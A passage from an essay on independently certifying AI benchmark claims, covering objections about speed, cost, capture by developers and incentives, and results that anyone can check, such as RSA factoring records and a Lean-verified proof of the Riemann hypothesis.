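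Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, apply the same idea to grading. An AI judge would have to lock in its mark on a blockchain before learning which model wrote the answer. Their evidence that judges need this is thin. They had seven models mark answers to 58 questions, with and without the name of the model that wrote each answer. Their two summary tables compare 36 pairs of judge and answering model, and showing the name made a significant difference in three. Chance would produce about two. The scheme is still an easy precaution, though a judge might recognise a model by its style.

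### Four objections

Certification could keep up with AI releases, even though OpenAI presented a successor to GPT-6 Astra about two months after launching it and the solar tables appear only twice a year. The solar delay comes mostly from publishing and shipping, and neither applies to software. Artificial Analysis had its own results for GPT-6.2 Astra on the day of release, so a certifier with early access could do the same. In response to the related complaint that standards lag behind technology, Wasi and colleagues suggest rare major revisions with smaller extensions in between, since constant changes would force everyone to recertify. In an AI table, the rules could stay fixed for years while the benchmarks changed.

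Cost is a more serious objection for small developers than for large ones. At Claude Fable 5.2's costs on FrontierCode, five runs of 200 tasks would cost between $6,720 and $44,700, depending on the effort setting. Fresh questions would probably cost more. At $1,000 each to write and check, a set of 200 would cost $200,000, or $10,000 per model if twenty models took the test in the same round. Wohnig and colleagues suggest modest fees and public money, with an existing neutral body such as NIST or MLCommons as host. A table of records wouldn't need open-ended investigations like METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, which Stan reports used $400,000 worth of tokens.

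OpenAI paid for the credits used in that inquiry, which leads to the third objection, that developers could capture the certifiers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The best reply is a system in which developers pay into a common fund, the compilers assign a certifier at random, and no developer can veto a result. Certifiers could still favour a developer because of friendships or hopes of a future job, but publishing transcripts and having a second laboratory repeat some tests would make favouritism easier to notice.

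The hardest objection to answer is that developers have little incentive to seek certification, since they already get publicity from their own figures and a certified figure might be lower. In photovoltaics, the pressure to certify comes from other researchers. In Cosmos' *The leaderboards of solar power*, Martin Green says of the efficiency tables, "If the result doesn't appear in there, it's not treated as credible." But funders helped establish that attitude. After the oil embargoes of the 1970s, the US government funded solar research, and its contractors had to have their cells measured at a national laboratory.

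Large buyers could do the same for AI by refusing to consider uncertified scores. Wasi and colleagues cite the recent precedent of software component lists, which became a standard requirement after a US executive order and the purchasing rules that followed it. Competition might also be enough. Euro NCAP's crash tests have been voluntary since they began in 1997. Car makers first complained that no car could get the top rating, but Volvo got it five months later. Competition could also lead AI companies to certify their scores, but crash tests gave buyers information they couldn't get elsewhere, and seeing a certified score of 85% beside an advertised 88% would give them less reason to change supplier.

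Investors might want certificates too. Pardasani and Singh blame unverified claims about DeepSeek's R1 model for the $589 billion that NVIDIA lost in market value on 27 January 2025. A certificate might not have prevented the fall. Epoch AI's score for R1 on GPQA Diamond was almost identical to DeepSeek's, so investors would only have known sooner that the claim was sound.

### Achievements that anyone can check

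Some AI achievements don't need a certifier, because anyone can check the output. In September 2026, people using AI coding agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number. Such a number is the product of two large primes, published to test how hard it is to find them. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits, or 270 digits, with Claude. Finding the factors of a number that size is extremely hard, but any laptop can check them in a fraction of a second by multiplying them.

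The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, can be checked in a similar way. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People only have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing extra. Lean's community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer, along with a later version of 76,000 lines.

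Most of the problems with benchmark scores disappear here. No model could have memorised a proof that didn't exist, and neither the harness Claude used nor the number of failed attempts affects whether a proof is correct. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts an earlier set of checkable mathematical results from OpenAI with the difficulty of verifying how AI systems behave. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public testing tools with built-in formal reasoning checks. These would help where a task can be stated formally, as in mathematics and some programming, but the criteria for good medical advice, for example, are hard to state in a formal language such as Lean.

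Checking establishes the result, but not how much of the work the AI did alone. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A computer can verify every line of the proof without showing who contributed which ideas. In the RSA factorisations, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines. That is impressive engineering, but the records also depended on other people's algorithms and a lot of hardware.

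One success is also weak evidence of how often a model would succeed, because a company that tries a hundred famous problems and solves one will announce only the one it solved.

A certified table should therefore list such achievements separately, without a percentage. Each entry would name the result and who checked it, then describe what the humans contributed, which earlier work the AI used, how much computation the AI used and how many similar problems it had failed to solve. Only this description would need a certifier, who would have to rely on the transcripts.

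The certifier could also try to repeat the work without human help. For factoring, it could give the same agent a smaller number that nobody has factored. A repeat of the Riemann proof would have to use the original snapshot of Claude without internet access, because later models may have trained on the published proof.
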